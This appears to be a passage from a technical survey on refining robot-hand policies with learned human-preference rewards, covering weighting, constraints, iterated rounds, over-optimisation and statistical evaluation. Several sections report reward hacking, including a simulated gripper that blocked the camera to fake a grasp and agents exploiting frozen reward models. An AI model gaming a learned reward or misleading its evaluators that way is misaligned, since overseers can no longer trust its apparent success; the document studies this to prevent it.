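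A theorem in the paper guarantees, under strict conditions, that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. People must answer without error and judge by regret, the comparisons must include every trajectory that either policy can produce, and the repaired reward must agree with every answer. "At least as good" here means by the standard that people apply. If they judged only how natural the hands look, the theorem would guarantee only that the hands look at least as natural as the reference policy's, and task success could still fall.

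### Leaving the trade-off open

The designers can also postpone choosing the weight until they see how it trades one objective against the other. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) treat a written baseline reward and human preferences as two separate objectives. They first train a policy on the baseline, then collect comparisons and train a reward estimator that yields Pareto-optimal policies, meaning no other policy improves one objective without worsening the other. They tested this with real human preferences on a robot that moves among people.

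For the hands, this might produce one policy with 80% success and a naturalness score of 0.2, and another with 75% success and a score of 0.6. A third with 70% success and a score of 0.5 would be excluded because the second is better on both measures. The designers could then decide whether the extra naturalness is worth losing five percentage points of success, which is easier than deciding whether $\alpha$ should be 0.1 or 0.2.

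This approach requires someone to train several policies for each task and choose among them. Cao and colleagues criticise it because the weights still need manual tuning. With 17 tasks and five weights, the hand study would need 85 sets of fine-tuned policies.

### Setting a floor under task performance

If the designers already know how much success they can afford to lose, they can write that limit into the problem. Let $J_{\text{nat}}$ be a policy's expected naturalness and $J_{\text{task}}$ its expected task performance. The constrained form is

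$$\max_\pi J_{\text{nat}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \ge d,$$

where $d$ is the floor. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to solve such problems, which turns the constraint into a term with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_{\text{nat}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - d\big).$$

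Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier $\lambda$. For instance, with a success floor of 70%, a step size of 2 and a current $\lambda$ of 1.0, a success rate of 60% raises $\lambda$ by 2 × 0.10, to 1.2. The task counts for more in the next policy update. If success later reaches 75%, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 and naturalness counts for relatively more.

Dividing the expression by $\lambda$ puts a weight of $1/\lambda$ on naturalness, where the combined reward for the hands has $\alpha c$. The constrained form is therefore a weighted sum in which the designers specify the performance they will accept and the weight is found during training.

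Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, used this form on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Their style reward comes from demonstrations instead of comparisons, but a naturalness model could replace it in the formula. They set the floor as a fraction of the best task performance so far. They train on the task alone during a warm-up phase to get the initial floor, then raise it whenever the policy beats its previous best. For the hands, the original policies could provide the initial floor without a warm-up.

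Their method estimates separately how much each action helps the task and how much it helps the style, and rescales both estimates to a common size. It then weights the task estimate by $\sigma(\lambda)$ and the style estimate by $1-\sigma(\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and adds them. At $\lambda = 0$ the two have equal weight, and at $\lambda = 2$ the task has 88% of the weight. The rescaling serves the same purpose as $c$, but adding a constant to the reward does not distort it.

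The benefit of adapting the style weight is clearest in the humanoid tests. The demonstrations came from flat ground, but the robot had to cross stairs and stepping stones too. With a fixed style weight of one half, the humanoid imitated the demonstrations well but failed on the harder terrain. The adaptive version earned about as much task reward as a policy trained on the task alone. Across all six tasks, it also matched the demonstrations better than any other method that could do the task. Wen and colleagues report that a real four-legged robot used 14.5% less mechanical energy, which suggests that a better style can sometimes save energy.

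The multiplier can be difficult to control. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) warns that the method is sensitive to the starting value of $\lambda$ and prone to oscillation. While success is below the floor, $\lambda$ keeps rising, so by the time the policy recovers, the weight on the task may be far too high. Training then gives naturalness too little weight until $\lambda$ falls, and $\lambda$ may then fall too far. *PPO-EAL* (2026), a method for safe robot control, adds a penalty proportional to the square of any violation. This penalty acts immediately and disappears when the policy meets the constraint, which should make convergence smoother, but designers must choose its coefficient as well as learning rates for the policy and the multiplier.

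Measurement noise is another problem. If the true success rate is 70%, an estimate from 100 attempts has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so random error would often change $\lambda$. With 2,048 simulated attempts, the standard error falls to about one point, and the simulator for the hands can run that many copies at once. If the floor is based on the best performance so far, a lucky measurement raises it permanently.

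Wen and colleagues set a floor on the expected task reward, but it should be on the success rate. On the catching tasks, a policy could hold a badly rotated object, lose only a fifth of its task reward and stay above a floor of 75%. The designers could give a separate reward of 1 for each successful attempt and set the floor on its average, while keeping the original task reward to guide learning.

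The roles can also be reversed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the policy maximises task reward while keeping a cost learned from preferences at or below zero. For the hands, this would mean doing the task as well as possible while looking natural enough. That might be the better choice for a robot working beside people who won't tolerate alarming movements. But comparisons alone don't determine which score counts as "natural enough", so someone would have to watch videos across the range of scores and choose the limit.

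### What each form guarantees and what it needs

The entries below assume that training finds the best policy for its objective, which it may not do.

| Form | Limit on harm to the task | What the designers must tune |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus naturalness at a fixed weight | loss of task reward per step is at most twice the weight | a weight for each task |
| Same, with adaptive scale $c$ | loss is at most a share $2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$ of the task reward, if rewards are positive | $\alpha$ and the averaging period |
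| Naturalness minus KL penalty | none, apart from any skill kept from the reference policy | $\beta$ and the reference policy |
| Bounded offset trained on the sum | none if the offset can outweigh the prior reward | scale of the prior reward |
| Correction that mostly lowers rewards | no worse than the reference policy by people's own standard, under strict conditions | $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and the reference policy |
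| Set of Pareto-optimal policies | none until someone chooses a policy | the weights to try and the final choice |
| Floor on task performance | average performance stays at or above the floor | the floor, the starting $\lambda$ and its step size |

For hands that already complete their tasks, the combined reward is a reasonable place to start because it needs only one constant. Training at $\alpha$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on a few tasks would show how quickly success falls as naturalness improves. If the smallest value lowers success too much on some tasks but has no visible effect on others, no single $\alpha$ will suit them all, and a floor is worth the extra work. Designers can also shift the weight gradually from task reward to human preference on a schedule, but a schedule doesn't adjust if success starts to fall.

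A floor on success constrains only the average success rate. A hand could meet a 70% floor and still fail whenever the ball arrives from the left, and the multiplier would not change in response. If such cases matter, each needs its own floor and multiplier.

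## Repeating the cycle and knowing when to stop

A small weight or a floor limits how much task success a policy can lose, but neither makes the naturalness score correct. The preference model learns from comparisons of movements that the policies made before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes those movements, so the model then scores finger positions that no labeller has judged. It will overrate some of them, and training will reinforce those.

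### How correcting one fault can produce another

Suppose, as an invented example, that some policies in the first round catch the ball with their fingers bent about 30 degrees, and others with their fingers bent 70 degrees and crossed. Labellers prefer the first group. Crossing and strong bending always occur together in this pool, so the model can fit the labellers' answers by penalising bend alone. If it scores a 30-degree bend 0.2 and a 70-degree bend −0.6, the score drops by 0.02 per degree. If the model extends that line beyond the pool, it gives a perfectly straight finger a score of 0.8.

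Fine-tuning on this score uncrosses the fingers but then keeps straightening them, until some hands catch the ball between stiff, straight fingers. Labellers never expressed a preference for straight fingers, because none of the videos showed any.

In the second round, some policies have straight fingers and others have stopped at a bend of 20 degrees. Labellers prefer the bent fingers. The new model has to fit both sets of answers, so it might score a 25-degree bend 0.5 and give negative scores to both straight and crossed fingers. More fine-tuning then brings the fingers back to a relaxed curve.

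This works only if the researchers keep the old comparisons. A model trained only on the second round would learn that people prefer 20 degrees of bend to 0, and the simplest rule that fits is that more bend is better. Fine-tuning on that rule could bring back the crossed fingers.

The correction also depends on some policies having stopped short of going fully straight. If none had, the researchers would have to pair some of the new videos with videos from earlier rounds to learn that people dislike the stiffness.

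### Four rounds on the simulated hands

Ding and colleagues used the following schedule for each policy:

| Round | Training before people compare videos | Comparisons collected so far | Share from the newest policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 episodes on the task reward | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 5,000 more episodes, with the naturalness score added | 2,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 5,000 more | 3,000 | 33% |
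| 4 | 5,000 more | 4,000 | 25% |

Each later round continues from the previous round's checkpoints. It also keeps the diversity loss, which may help prevent all the policies from developing the same new fault. The researchers retrain the naturalness model on all the comparisons collected so far, starting from the previous round's network.

Starting each round from the previous round's network gives the oldest answers extra influence. By the fourth round, the network has trained on the first 1,000 comparisons in four stages and on the newest 1,000 in only one. It may have memorised the early answers. Training a fresh network each round would treat all the answers equally, but Ding and colleagues do not compare the two approaches.

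Only the newest comparisons show the policies' current behaviour, and they make up a smaller share of the data every round. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would have enough weight. Discarding older answers risks losing what the model learned from them, as in the example of the fingers. Keeping all the comparisons but sampling the newest more often would be a reasonable compromise.

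### What the more neutral scores could mean

Ding and colleagues found that the naturalness model's scores for groups of policies on eight tasks grew more neutral over the first three rounds. They interpret this as a "more delicate preference", meaning that the obvious faults have gone and the model now has to make finer distinctions.

More neutral scores could also mean that the model can no longer tell the behaviours apart. Each round adds more answers that depend on things missing from the joint data, such as a lurching arm, and these contradictory answers push the scores closer together. Ding and colleagues say that a useful model should have a clear preference among the existing policies for each task, so by that standard more neutral scores are a bad sign.

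People's preference for the corrected policies was much stronger after the last round than after the first, so the model was probably still useful after the first round. This comparison doesn't show whether it was still useful in the third or fourth.

The scores alone can't settle it either, because both the model and the policies changed between rounds. A better test would use every round's model to score the same old videos, including some with twisted fingers. If the latest model still scores twisted fingers much lower but scores the new policies about equally, the researchers' explanation is probably right. If the gap has also shrunk on the old videos, the model has lost a distinction it used to make.

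New human answers would also help. If people prefer one group of policies to another 70% of the time, the model's scores for the two groups should differ by about 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 0.1 predicts only 52.5%, so a model with that gap would miss a difference that people can see.

Flatter scores also weaken the naturalness term. If the gap between the best and worst movements shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 while $\alpha$ stays the same, the policy has a quarter of the incentive to improve. Christiano and colleagues rescale their learned reward to a constant spread, which would prevent this, but it would also amplify noise if the remaining differences in score were only noise.

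### Collecting every comparison at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons are collected at the beginning of training. Normally, in their simulated robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from an untrained policy and the rest are collected as the agent learns. The rate of new comparisons gradually falls, reaching half its initial level after two million frames. In the test, a program with access to the true reward supplied the answers, 700 for each robot task and roughly 5,000 for each Atari game, so human error did not affect the result.

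The agents performed poorly. As they learned, they reached situations that were rare or absent in the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Early clips probably showed many points lost and few won, since an untrained player rarely scores.

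A later study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found persistent reward hacking only when the preference feedback was frozen.

A fixed model sometimes works, though. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained agents against frozen reward models that had learned from pretraining data instead of human preferences. The frozen model was good enough when that data already captured the true reward. In a test environment named Absent Supervisor, the data did not capture it, and the agent exploited the model's errors until its own performance collapsed.

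A single round on the hands would be less risky than the test in Pong, because the policies in the first comparisons can already do their tasks and the task reward applies throughout. A poor naturalness model could still make the fingers stiff, but the policy would lose task reward if it stopped catching the ball.

### How far a policy can pursue a learned score

Over-optimisation occurs when training against a learned reward raises the score while the quality that score is meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of collecting human judgements, they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained a language model against the smaller ones. They could then check the language model's results using the large model's score,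 which they call the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain has gone by $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. With invented values of 0.3 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 for $\beta$, the gain peaks at 0.74 when $d$ is 7.4 and returns to zero when $d$ is 20.1.

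Gao and colleagues describe two main kinds of error in the learned score. The first is random noise. If noise and true quality vary by equal amounts, each extra point of learned score brings only half a point of true quality on average. In their simple model, this slows the improvement but never reverses it. The second occurs when the reward model scores outputs unlike its training data, as with the straight fingers. They expect this kind to cause most of the decline.

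A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in their experiments. It had much the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result could depend on the training settings. The limit of 5,000 episodes per round on the hands may therefore give some of the same protection.

They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. The threshold may be different for finger movements, but the hand study reached 2,000 comparisons only in its second round, and some of those answers were "not sure".

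### What extra rounds achieve

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also implies that new rounds do not remove the loss caused by random noise.

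Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated cycles directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, running four rounds with small language models and again using a larger reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains flattened after three rounds. When policies moved far from their starting point, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth.

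Average scores could give false reassurance. The average learned and gold scores got closer with each round, but their distributions still differed when a policy had moved far from its starting point. For the hands, this is a reason to watch the highest-scoring videos as well as track the mean.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of passing information from one round to the next. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, ahead of using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was less effective when the models were small, though larger models narrowed the gap.

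Training worked best when each round started from the original policy, before any preference training. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. By then their behaviour varied too little for training to find something better, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a mixture of old and new network weights led to steady improvement but did not rescue the worst runs.

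The hand study pools all its comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, but continues training from the latest policies, which they found risky. Their result may not transfer to the hands, because they tested continuation with a fixed-size sample of comparisons and with the learned score as the main objective. A language model can also restart from a fluent original policy, but the hands would restart with twisted fingers, so each round would have to remove that fault again and might need more than 5,000 episodes. Restarting still makes sense when a round introduces a fault that further fine-tuning fails to remove.

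More comparisons allow a policy to move further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ different responses. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $2M$ responses improves only slowly as $M$ grows. When $K$ is already much larger than $\log M$, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation.

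If the data are the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises the possible improvement by about 10%. The formula fitted the researchers' experiments well, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter model rather than by people. But they selected among responses that a fixed policy had already written instead of training a new policy, and all the comparisons came from that fixed policy. A second round on the hands adds judgements of the movements that fine-tuning has just produced, which may be much more useful than another 1,000 comparisons of the original policies.

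### Behaviour that looks right only from one camera

All these experiments with artificial judges assume that the judge's answer is correct. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments do not cover cases where people choose something that only appears to match what they want.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera. This looked to labellers as if the robot were holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that labellers could judge depth.

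More rounds would not necessarily have helped. If every new video uses the same camera, people keep preferring the false grasp, and their choices reinforce the reward model's high score for it. The learned score and the human preference then rise together, so comparing the two does not reveal the problem.

In the hand tasks, the task reward measures the object's actual position, so a false catch would receive little reward. Nothing similar checks how the fingers look, so a policy could gain labellers' approval by hiding its crossed fingers behind the palm. If people prefer the new policy from the usual camera but not from a second one, the researchers should change the labelling view and collect those comparisons again.

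### Rules for stopping

Some signals are reasons to end the whole cycle, while others are reasons to interrupt one round and return to an earlier checkpoint.

| Signal | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People split about evenly between the new policies and the previous round's, two rounds in a row | End the cycle | Inference |
| The learned score rises, but human preference does not | Return to an earlier checkpoint and collect new comparisons | Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues observed the pattern with artificial judges; the response is inference |
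| Task success falls below a floor set beforehand | Return to the last policies above the floor and reduce the naturalness weight | Inference; fine-tuning lowered average success on the hands |
| Three rounds are complete | Continue only if the third brought a clear gain | Wolf and colleagues found smaller gains after three rounds on language models |
| Preference disappears from a second camera | Change the view before collecting more comparisons | OpenAI observed a false grasp; the rule is inference |

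None of these studies tested a complete set of stopping rules on robots. Ding and colleagues chose four rounds but did not show that four is better than three or five.

Later rounds can still improve the agent after an even split. After the first round, people showed little preference between the tuned hands and the original ones, yet they clearly preferred the final policies. A rule that ended the cycle at the first even split would have stopped the study too soon, so the table requires two in a row.

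A small sample can also hide a real preference. If half of 500 answers are "not sure", 250 remain, and a true preference of 55% to 45% could easily look like a tie. An even split can also mean that both sets of policies look equally bad. Labellers can check for this by watching the new policies without comparing them to the others and noting any obvious faults.

The second rule requires human answers during fine-tuning, not just at the end of a round. The researchers could save a checkpoint every 1,000 episodes and collect 50 comparisons between each checkpoint and the policies that began the round. Five checkpoints would take 250 answers, or about 40 to 85 minutes of labelling. Fifty answers can reveal only a large change, so a small dip at one checkpoint is a reason to collect more answers before going back.

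Measuring task success takes much less work, because the simulator can count successes without labellers. The researchers should set the minimum acceptable success rate before they see the new videos. Otherwise, they may accept more dropped balls than they had intended because the hand moves gracefully.

The cycle can stop at different times for different tasks. If the hands look natural when passing an object from one to the other but not when handling the bottle, the researchers can leave the passing policies alone and use the remaining comparisons on the bottle task. Comparisons from the finished task can stay in the training set, since they still show how people judge whether finger movements look natural.

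## Measuring naturalness and task success after each round

To decide whether a round helped, researchers need to know which policies people now prefer and how often each completes its task. Ding and colleagues measured both. To measure preference, they had labellers compare corrected policies with the originals on the same interface the labellers had used for the training comparisons. Each row below is based on 500 comparisons.

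| Test | Corrected preferred | Original preferred | Not sure | Preference margin | Corrected, leaving out "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, round one | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 2.9 points | 53% |
| Training tasks, round four | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 22.3 points | 73% |
| Four unseen tasks, round four | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 11.9 points | 66% |

The naturalness model received no comparisons from the four unseen tasks during its training.

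After round four, the corrected policies won 35.7% of comparisons and the original policies won 13.4%. The study's headline gain of 22.3% is the difference between these figures, in percentage points. The corrected policies won about 2.7 times as many comparisons as the original ones, not 22.3% more. Nobody measured how much more naturally the hands moved, so the gain is not a 22.3% improvement in naturalness.

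### What the "not sure" answers change

About half of the answers on the training tasks were "not sure", so the result depends on how one counts them. Leaving them out makes sense for judging whether fine-tuning changed the hands' behaviour in a way people like. When labellers saw a clear difference in round four, they chose the corrected policy 73% of the time.

In round four, labellers saw a clear improvement in about 36% of pairs, a clear decline in 13%, and no clear difference in the rest. Someone deciding whether the method is worth the effort should include the pairs with no clear difference.

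The margin is convenient for comparing rounds, as long as the labellers' instructions stay the same. If Ding and colleagues had asked unsure labellers for a best guess, the extra answers would probably have split more evenly, lowering the 73%.

The margin on the unseen tasks is about half the margin on the training tasks, more likely because fine-tuning changed the movement less visibly than because the naturalness model often pushed it in the wrong direction. "Not sure" answers rose from 51% to 62%, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors, while the corrected policies' share of clear preferences fell only from 73% to 66%, or about 1.6 standard errors. Both readings are useful because the margin alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

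### How much of the margin could be chance

If people had no real preference, each clear answer would be like a coin toss. The standard error of the margin over $n$ comparisons would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_c + p_o}{n}},$$

where $p_c$ and $p_o$ are the shares of comparisons won by the corrected and original policies. In round one this comes to $\sqrt{0.473/500}$, or about 3.1 points. The margin of 2.9 points is therefore 0.9 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a margin at least that large, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time. In round four the standard error is again about 3.1 points, but the margin is 7.1 times as large. On the unseen tasks, the margin is 4.3 standard errors from zero.

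These calculations assume that the 500 answers are independent, but they are not, because the same five people gave all of them. A labeller who dislikes straight fingers applies that preference to every pair, so 100 answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from 100 people. With ten policies per task and about 29 comparisons, each policy also appears about three times, and one unusually ugly policy can lose all three comparisons.

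Even weak dependence between answers from the same labeller can substantially increase the standard error. If each labeller judged 100 pairs and any two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05 (an invented figure), the variance of the margin would be about $1 + 99 \times 0.05 \approx 6$ times as large. The standard error would be 2.4 times as large, and the round-four result would fall from 7.1 standard errors to 2.9.

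Researchers who test real robots face the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that trials can be correlated because they share equipment or an operator. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) proposes a test in which each job starts from the state the last one left, and it recommends treating the whole run as one observation or otherwise accounting for the dependence. It also warns that the standard statistical correction can be unreliable with few runs. Five labellers would be too few for a similar correction.

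One can, however, treat each task as a single observation. *VoLo* (2026), a study of robots that carry out long spoken or written instructions, does this with a test that averages the differences between two methods on each task. If the methods are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test reverses signs at random and checks how often the average is as large as the real one.

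In round four, 16 of the 17 tasks had a non-zero margin, and only two of the 65,536 possible combinations of signs produce an average as high as the one Ding and colleagues observed. The preference for the corrected policies therefore doesn't depend on treating 500 related answers as independent. It still depends on the labellers, because the same five people judged every task.

### Results on each task

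The table lists the margins in percentage points, starting with the largest in round four. The success rates are averages over ten training runs, measured after the final round.

| Task | Margin, round one | Margin, round four | Success, original | Success, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapping a pen | +14 | +74 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Handing over an object | −7 | +52 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Pushing a block | +8 | +41 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
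| Opening a door outward | +24 | +33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0 | +29 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Closing a door inward | −18 | +27 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Catching, hands side by side | −26 | +26 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Turning an object in one hand | −3 | +24 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lifting a pot | +14 | +24 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Operating a switch | −3 | +18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Handling scissors | +17 | +14 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
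| Opening a door inward | −3 | +12 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Stacking blocks | 0 | +7 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Catching underarm | +21 | +7 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Throwing two objects at once | −5 | +4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Catching, overarm to underarm | +20 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Grasping and placing an object | −8 | −3 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

In round one, the corrected policies led on seven tasks, tied on two and trailed on eight. In round four, they led on 15, tied on one and trailed on one.

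Some of those leads are tiny. The percentages for throwing two objects fit a score of 7 to 6, with 13 answers of "not sure". The two largest leads are much clearer. The pen results fit 20 wins, no losses and seven "not sure", and the handover results fit 17 wins and one loss. Even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, testing each of the 17 tasks at the usual 5% level would produce about one false finding, so the leads in the middle of the table are only suggestive.

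Results differed widely between the pen and grasping tasks. On the pen task, labellers preferred the corrected policy in 74% of comparisons and the original in none, and average success rose from 0.66 to 0.78. On the grasping task, they slightly preferred the original policy, and average success fell from 0.82 to 0.61. With ten training runs per version, that fall is about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance. Even so, these results give no reason to use the corrected policy for grasping and placing objects.

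The overall average hides this difference, as well as tasks where the policies rarely succeed. On the pot task, the corrected policy moved more naturally and labellers preferred it by 24 points, but it never lifted the pot high enough to succeed. The original policy succeeded in a tenth of attempts.

Task success may also have influenced the naturalness judgements. Across the 16 tasks other than the one-handed task, whose scores are suspect, the round-four margins tend to be larger where success held up better. The correlation is about 0.6, or about 0.4 without the pen task. Dropping an object may have made the movement seem less natural, or natural finger movements may have helped with some tasks. Comparing only pairs in which both policies succeeded would help to separate these explanations, but Ding and colleagues report no such analysis.

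### The loss of task success

Average success on the 17 training tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Success fell on 11 tasks, rose on four and stayed the same on two. The torque and energy penalties reduced success more, though Ding and colleagues tested those on only four tasks.

One entry probably exaggerates the fall. For turning an object in one hand, the original policies have a success rate of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.94 across ten runs. But if ten rates between 0 and 1 average 0.98, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.15. The 0.98 must therefore be a mistake or measure something other than an ordinary success rate.

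Ding and colleagues' score for the hand task may be a count of successes. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which introduced the simulator, includes a task in which a Shadow Hand turns a cube to a target orientation. It measures performance in consecutive successes per episode, and some of its policies reach 37. The code for this task in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) adds to the total each time the hand reaches a goal, so the total can exceed 1. If Ding and colleagues used the same measure, the original hands reached about one orientation per attempt and the corrected hands 0.4. That would be a real loss, but a count shouldn't be averaged with success rates.

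Without this task, the averages are 0.53 and 0.48, so the drop shrinks from 0.08 to 0.05. If each of the remaining 16 tasks is treated as one observation, this drop is about 2.4 standard errors. A small average drop is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

The definition of success is another problem. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 learning-based methods for robot hands and read much of the code released with them. He found that Bi-DexHands, the set of tasks used here, reports rewards and normalised scores but never a success rate. Its code tests for success only in four catching tasks, by checking whether the object is within 3 centimetres of its goal, regardless of orientation. Success rates on the other tasks must use some other definition.

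If Ding and colleagues used the 3-centimetre test, the catches must have been lost because the hands missed the target position more often, not because the objects were badly rotated.

### Unseen tasks

For each unseen task, the researchers trained ten original policies for 50,000 episodes, then fine-tuned ten policies for another 20,000 with the naturalness model from round four.

| Unseen task | Corrected preferred | Original preferred | Success, original | Success, corrected |
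|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a pen, hands side by side | 32.7% | 8.6% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Throwing two objects, hands side by side | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Catching a pen underarm | 21.9% | 13.4% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grasping and placing an egg | 20.9% | 14.7% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Labellers preferred the corrected policies on all four tasks, and average success barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. This is encouraging because the preference model had been trained without human comparisons from any of these tasks. On the throwing task, neither version ever met the strict condition for where the balls must end up, so labellers were judging only the throws.

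However, four tasks are too few to reach significance in a test that treats each task as one observation. If the methods were equally good, all four margins would still favour the corrected policies one time in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The tasks also closely resemble the training tasks. Two replace the thrown object with a pen, one uses an egg in the grasping task, and the last changes the placement of the hands when throwing two objects. All four use the same hands and simulator. The result supports transfer to new objects and arrangements, but it is little evidence of transfer to a task such as tying a knot.

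### The judges and the extra training

The five people who supplied the training comparisons also judged the results. This is a fair way to check whether the model learned their preferences, but it doesn't show that other people would agree. If all five disliked a raised thumb, the model would learn to penalise it, and they would then rate the corrected policies higher for lowering it. After several hours of watching these hands, the labellers may also have noticed details that a newcomer would miss, or learned to recognise the corrected style.

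Ding and colleagues report human comparisons with the original policies only for rounds one and four. The margin may have grown steadily, or it may have reached 22 points in round three and stayed there. If it stayed there, the last 1,000 training comparisons made no difference that people could see. Measuring rounds two and three as well would have taken another 1,000 answers, or about three to six hours of work, and would have given direct evidence about when to stop.

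The corrected policies also trained for longer than the original ones. By round four they had received at least 15,000 episodes of fine-tuning on top of the original 20,000. On the unseen tasks, they received 20,000 on top of 50,000. Ding and colleagues do not report giving the original policies the same extra training.

This could have inflated the preference margin. A policy's actions usually become less random as it trains, so movement might look smoother after another 15,000 episodes even without a naturalness score. The near tie in round one suggests that a short period of extra training doesn't produce a visible gain by itself, but it is weak evidence about a period three times as long. The extra training on the task reward probably raised task success, so the naturalness score may have reduced it by more than the measured five points.

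The researchers could settle this by continuing to train each original policy, as a control, for the same number of episodes with the weight on naturalness set to zero. That would take computing time but no labelling until the final comparison.

### The test on a real hand

The researchers had only one physical Shadow Hand available, mounted on a UR10e robotic arm, and controlled both ten times per second. They fine-tuned policies in simulation for two tasks, then ran the resulting action sequences on the robot. In the first task, the hand pulls the cap off a pen anchored to the table and moves it away. In the second, it pushes a cube towards a target position.

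The researchers judged the reported gains in smoothness and task performance themselves, since no labellers compared the real movements. They found the difference in style clearest with the pen, which is a favourable example because that task also had the largest preference margin in simulation and the largest gain in success.

Two trials per setting can establish little. Suppose a corrected policy succeeded both times and the original policy failed both times. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a success rate estimated from few trials, runs from 34% to 100% for the corrected policy and from 0% to 66% for the original. Both policies could therefore have a true success rate of 50%. If they did, one would succeed twice and the other would fail twice about one time in eight.

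Small tests like this are common. The papers in Abuelsamen's survey that report the number of real trials per task or condition most often report ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, calculates that ten attempts leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points around a 50% success rate, and recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about a single task. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference between two policies takes 57 matched pairs of trials. For the pen, that would be 114 attempts, or about two hours at a minute each, not counting repairs.

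The real-hand test therefore shows that policies tuned for naturalness can work on a physical hand, which simulation alone could not show. It does not establish that they work better there than the original policies.

### A protocol for the next study

The researchers should write down the success criterion for every task before training the corrected policies. Abuelsamen attributes this advice to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who also recommend that someone who did not write the criterion score the attempts. For a simulated catch, the criterion might require the object to stay within 3 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal for half a second, which a program can check on every attempt.

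The people who judge the final behaviour should not have supplied any training comparisons. They should not know which policy is which, and the program should randomise which one appears on the left. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared pairs of robot policies knowing only the network addresses of the servers that ran them. Each evaluator gave a preference, a separate progress score from 0 to 100 and a written reason. The same format would suit the hands. The written reasons would help show when task success influenced a preference, for example if a judge wrote "it dropped the ball".

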